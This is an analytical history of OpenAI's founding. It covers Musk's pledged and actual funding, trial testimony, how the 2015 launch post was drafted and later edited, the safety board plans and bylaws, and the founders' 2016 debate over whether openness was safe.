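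Services could be worth more than cash to an AI laboratory, since computing was one of its largest needs. The best-documented example is Microsoft, which was not among the nine. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the non-binding terms of a proposed deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. If OpenAI used all of it, the $50 million discount would be worth more than everything Musk gave in cash and rent. The judge found that Microsoft did supply discounted computing in 2016, in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Amazon and Infosys may have planned to contribute in a similar way, but the launch post does not specify what either would give.

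These totals undermine Musk's testimony that he "provided all of the initial funding", which The Decoder reported from Reuters' coverage. His own account at the time also contradicts it. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, he described the laboratory as "a non-profit funded by me and a few others". He may well have provided most of the funding in 2016, but the five-year total cannot show whether he did.

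### Whether Musk broke his promise

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Savitt, asked Musk whether he had in the end contributed a billion dollars, Bloomberg reported. Musk replied that he had grown concerned about OpenAI's direction around 2017 and had started losing trust in the team. He also said he had contributed his reputation and ideas: "Without me, it would not exist." After the judge told him to answer the question, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

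Musk added that his money and other contributions were together worth more than $100 million, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). His name and contacts were certainly worth something, as the email to Huang shows. But in 2023 he wrote that he had "donated" about $100 million, without mentioning his reputation, and his explanation at the trial looks like an attempt to justify that figure.

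The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that Musk had promised OpenAI a billion dollars but, as far as he could judge, "reneged because he wanted to be in control". The case that Musk broke his promise is fairly strong. The promise had no expiry date, Musk called it real, and OpenAI used it to persuade people that the laboratory would last. OpenAI also came to need the money. By its account, the founders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Musk stopped his regular payments instead of offering more. In August 2017 Birchall, the manager of his family office, wrote to him that he had held off on the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep holding off, and Musk told him to do so.

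However, nobody in the published emails asks Musk to cover a shortfall, so he does not appear to have defaulted on his guarantee. The founders had announced that they would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years. Altman asked for $20 million a year, and Musk paid at that rate until the dispute over control.

The founders' behaviour in 2017 supports this second reading. In August, according to notes Musk's aide Shivon Zilis took of a meeting with them, Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million to start with, because a data centre alone might cost that much. If they could have drawn on the $1 billion, about a tenth of it would have paid for the data centre. OpenAI has since written that it needed far more than any of them, "especially Elon", thought a nonprofit could raise. In January 2018 Musk likewise told the others that a major expansion of OpenAI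 would require "a major increase in funds donated", without mentioning his own promise. By then, apparently, nobody involved regarded the $1 billion as money OpenAI could draw on. OpenAI did obtain $1 billion in July 2019, when Microsoft invested that amount in its new for-profit subsidiary.

Musk's explanation under oath, that he had lost trust, is only partly convincing. That is a good reason to stop giving, and he had warned Altman in October 2015 that he would not fund the wrong direction. But he paused his donations in August 2017, and on 20 September he emailed the others that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". In those weeks he was negotiating for a majority stake in a for-profit company and initial control of it. OpenAI needed the $5 million he withheld to pay salaries, and withholding it looks at least as much like pressure in that negotiation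 as a disappointed donor's response.

Musk kept paying the rent for two and a half years after leaving the board, and Altman said at the trial that he was still grateful for Musk's support, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. It is probably more useful to compare Musk's payments with the $60 million that Altman requested in February 2016. Including all of the rent, Musk fell about $22 million short. Even that may overstate what he owed, because his quarterly payments show that he accepted the rate but not that he agreed to all three years.

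## What the launch post promised on safety and openness

In the launch post, the founders announced the funding and described the nonprofit it would support, which would share its work with the world. They had settled on that form only in the previous three weeks. They had also privately discussed limits on sharing, which they left out of the announcement.

### From YC AI to OpenAI

On 20 November 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Musk objected to the structure and the tie to YC, and suggested pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary corporation. OpenAI published this exchange in December 2024 and wrote in the heading that Musk had questioned the nonprofit.

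Musk did question the nonprofit structure, but probably not for long. In another email that month, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity exempt from federal income tax. It would at some point try to earn more than it spent, and would add any surplus to its reserves. Musk also mentioned a call with Brockman, and the two had spoken on 22 November. If that was the call, he had come to favor a pure nonprofit within about two days. OpenAI included only the earlier email in its account of November 2015, so readers could easily conclude that Musk had opposed a nonprofit structure.

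Musk also suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any link to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded too much like replacing humans.

Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the next emails. On 23 November Brockman suggested the names Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, and Musk pointed out that "Axon" sounds a lot like "Exxon". Early the next morning he supported "Cogito", Latin for "I think". He wrote that most people wouldn't get the Latin, "but the ones we want to join will."

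On 3 December Musk wrote, "We could call this the Open AI Institute." This is the earliest use of the name in these emails, though he may have heard it in conversation. Five days later the laboratory's legal name was OpenAI, Inc.

### The drafts of 8 December

On the day of the incorporation, Musk sent Altman his own opening for the announcement, expecting the press to quote mostly from it. He wrote that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent", adding, "Not sure Greg totally gets that." This was unfair to Brockman, who had argued on 22 November that the message should appeal to researchers. Musk had then asked for a version aimed more at the general public, with a link to a detailed one for recruits.

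Altman replied with a revision about an hour later. Both drafts are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and the table compares them with the text OpenAI published three days later.

| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | Same as Musk's | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
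| Benefit of having no financial obligations | Not mentioned | "the maximal positive human impact" | "a positive human impact" |
| AI and individuals | "an extension of all individual human wills" | "an extension of individual human wills" | Same as Altman's |
| Distribution | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
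| Concentration | Power "not overly concentrated" | AI not "in the hands of the few" | Not mentioned |
| Terms for staff | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | Same as Musk's | "the work is difficult" |

The Verge concluded that the final text stayed close to Musk's draft. The first sentence did, as did the closing hope that the goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field". But Musk was reworking an announcement that Brockman had first drafted in November, so some of this wording may not be his.

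The middle of the opening changed more. Musk and Altman had both written that OpenAI would disseminate technology. In the published version, the founders stated a belief about how widely AI should be spread, but did not say OpenAI would share what it built. They also dropped the warning about concentrated power, although fear of Google's power was a main reason for founding the laboratory. The word "safely" was new, as neither man had mentioned safety in his draft. The published emails do not show who added it.

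OpenAI published the post on Friday 11 December, while many of the people it wanted to hire were at NIPS in Montreal. Fan (2015), writing for SingularityHUB, said the team made the announcement at the conference. Some attendees were interested in the questions the founders cared about. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported that many researchers were starting to think about the long-term implications of AI, and that the meeting included a symposium on ethical issues. But most of the programme was new mathematics and algorithms, and little of it was alarming.

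### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions", and it expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies.

The sentence on patents is the firmest because it has no exceptions, though OpenAI might never have applied for a patent. The sentence on publication is much looser. A laboratory can encourage its staff to publish and still hold back a particular paper, and OpenAI did not say who would decide. It did not promise to release everything, and the post does not use the term "open source".

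Some readers took it as a promise of open source anyway. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) appeared under the line "Open-sourcing AI development to prevent an AI superpower takeover." The name OpenAI surely encouraged that reading.

OpenAI wrote little about danger in the post. It said that human-level AI could bring benefits that were hard to fathom, but could equally "damage society if built or used incorrectly". That wording covers both accidents and misuse. Because it was hard to predict when such AI would arrive, OpenAI argued, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

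The launch post stated OpenAI's motives but did not list any safety research it planned to do or any tests it would run before releasing a system, and it named no person or committee responsible for safety. Altman had told Musk in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but the post's only explicit reference to it was the word "safely".

### The missing word

OpenAI has since removed that word. It appears in the copy of the post on the Future of Life Institute's website, dated 11 December 2015, and in the passage of OpenAI's text that the blogger Patrick Durusau copied at 11:55 that night. MIT Technology Review quoted it the next day. In June 2026, the sentence on OpenAI's own page ended "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI had also rearranged the opening paragraphs and updated its Twitter handle. The page still had its original date and no note of an edit.

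The change is hard to date. The copies suggest that OpenAI made it after 12 December 2015, but The Kurzweil Library's report, dated 11 December, already quotes the sentence without "safely". The report's writer joined two separate passages with an ellipsis and may have shortened the second. The library could also have revised its report later, or OpenAI could have had two versions online within hours of each other. It is certain only that OpenAI had made the change by June 2026, and none of these copies includes a reason for it.

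The edit matters to anyone who uses the current page as evidence of what OpenAI promised in 2015. The current post does not mention safety, and its ideal of wide distribution is unconditional. The original wording made distribution depend on safety, which would help OpenAI against Musk.

### The safety board and the bylaws

The founders had discussed a much more definite plan in private. Altman proposed a Safety Board in October 2015, according to The Verge's summary of his emails with Musk. He and Musk would be its first members, and they might add three more over the following year. Altman called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, which suggests that the researchers could not release such a system without the board's approval.

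By 20 November he had a different plan. The bylaws, a corporation's internal rules, would require the ordinary board of directors to consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Sutskever was to sit on the board and was about to become research director, so he would have been voting on whether to release his own team's work.

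OpenAI's founding documents include neither plan. OpenAI attached these documents to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. The first, the certificate of incorporation, legally created the organisation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Under the certificate, OpenAI's specific purpose is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI. The results are to benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes.

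The Verge quoted a different text, from an exhibit it described as the articles filed on 8 December 2015. That text gives the corporation's purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and says the corporation will seek to "distribute" its technology, with no mention of open source. The certificate in the California filing has a Delaware stamp from 8 December 2015 and does not contain the term "artificial general intelligence", so The Verge was probably quoting a later, amended certificate.

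The original certificate went further than the launch post by mentioning open source. It is the founding document that best supports Musk's view that OpenAI promised openness, although its phrases "will seek to" and "when applicable" leave the directors a great deal of discretion. The certificate does not mention safety.

The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, are eleven pages long and include no safety board and no rule about consent to dangerous releases. The directors had general authority over the corporation, so they could have stopped a release they knew about, but the bylaws did not require staff to ask them first. Nobody outside the board could use the bylaws to hold it to account, because the directors were also the corporation's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or change the rules. The only committee the bylaws required was an audit committee,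 once revenue reached $2 million.

The board may still have adopted a release rule in a separate resolution, and the researchers' contracts may have included one. Brockman mentioned an employment agreement in his offer email, but the published emails do not include its terms. If OpenAI had a settled procedure, it did not publicize it. In its June 2016 post *OpenAI technical goals*, OpenAI (2016) wrote that it was still "working to solidify our organization's governance structure" and would share its thoughts later that year.

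The registration form, which California received in August 2017, lists three directors: Altman, Musk and OpenAI's president, Christopher Clark. Sutskever, the only AI researcher on the board Altman had planned, is not listed. OpenAI eventually set up a body responsible for safety. Its October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) refers to a Safety and Security Committee and requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

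### Whether openness was safe

The founders thought wide distribution of AI was itself a form of safety. In answers he drafted for a magazine in March 2016, Brockman wrote that a large number of comparably capable agents could restrain a single malicious one. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

The argument for openness requires the agents to be roughly equal. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the policy of openness on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, in his essay "Should AI Be Open?" On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email that linked to the essay. OpenAI's published copy has the sender's name blacked out, but the trial exhibit identifies him as DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He congratulated Musk on landing a rocket and warned that open-sourcing AI was not a "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI was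 trying to catch, so he had his own reasons to discourage it, though that does not make his warning wrong.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever told the others in a written summary that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. If that happens, the first AI to take off becomes far more capable than all the others, so Brockman's balance of power never forms.

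Suppose also that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, so a careful team needs longer than a careless team that knows the same things. Finally, suppose that someone unscrupulous has an overwhelming amount of hardware. That person would normally still have to discover how to build the AI, but a laboratory that open-sources everything removes that obstacle. They can then skip the safety work, finish first and set off a takeoff that nobody can control.

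Each of these premises can be disputed. If progress is gradual, other groups have time to catch up or defend themselves, and wide distribution may work as Brockman hoped. If making an AI safe takes little extra effort, careful teams lose little by doing it. The argument is against releasing everything, including the final steps, and is much weaker against publishing early research that is still far from AGI.

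Sutskever did not dispute any of the premises and answered that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should share in "the fruits of AI after its built", but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, in a message that Internal Tech Emails reproduces from the trial record.

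This answers the objection only if OpenAI could recognise when it was getting close. Sutskever suggested no test for that, and the bylaws that took effect two days later gave nobody the task of deciding. His own view of the field also raised a difficulty. In February he told Musk that "we lack key ideas" and that large computing clusters, though worth having, were less important. If ideas were what the field lacked, a laboratory that published its best ones was giving away what a careless builder with plenty of hardware would need. In January 2018 Karpathy, by then at Tesla, raised a commercial version of this worry with Musk. He said that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

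In its response to Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI cited the exchange between Sutskever and Musk as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he understood, but his approval of Brockman's answers to Wired in March 2016 is stronger. A fact-checker at the magazine had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in all cases. He asked Musk whether he would say the same, and Musk wrote back, "Sounds good". Musk had good reason to read the draft carefully, because it was meant for a journalist.

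Openness was therefore conditional from early on. In June 2015 Altman left open-sourcing up for discussion. In the autumn he twice proposed a check on dangerous releases, and the December launch post included the word "safely". The main exception is Musk's draft of 8 December, in which he wrote "as broadly as possible" with no condition about safety.

But the founders also told the public less than they believed. Altman had planned a procedure for withholding dangerous technology, but the post alluded to this with only one adverb. In an email, Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason for sharing everything, whereas Brockman's draft for Wired mentioned only the benefit to the world. The researchers OpenAI hoped to recruit might have wanted to know that its openness was partly meant to attract them. When OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email in the body of its 2024 statement, it ended the quotation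 just before the words about recruitment.

Brockman told a magazine in March 2016 that the sharing might not last. OpenAI was less guarded when it applied to the IRS, the US tax authority, for tax exemption that September. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". It said it would release software under open-source licences but intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The passage the Associated Press quoted makes no exception for dangerous work. In the mission statement in its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI likewise wrote that it wanted to share its work openly. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI cut part of that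 statement in 2018.
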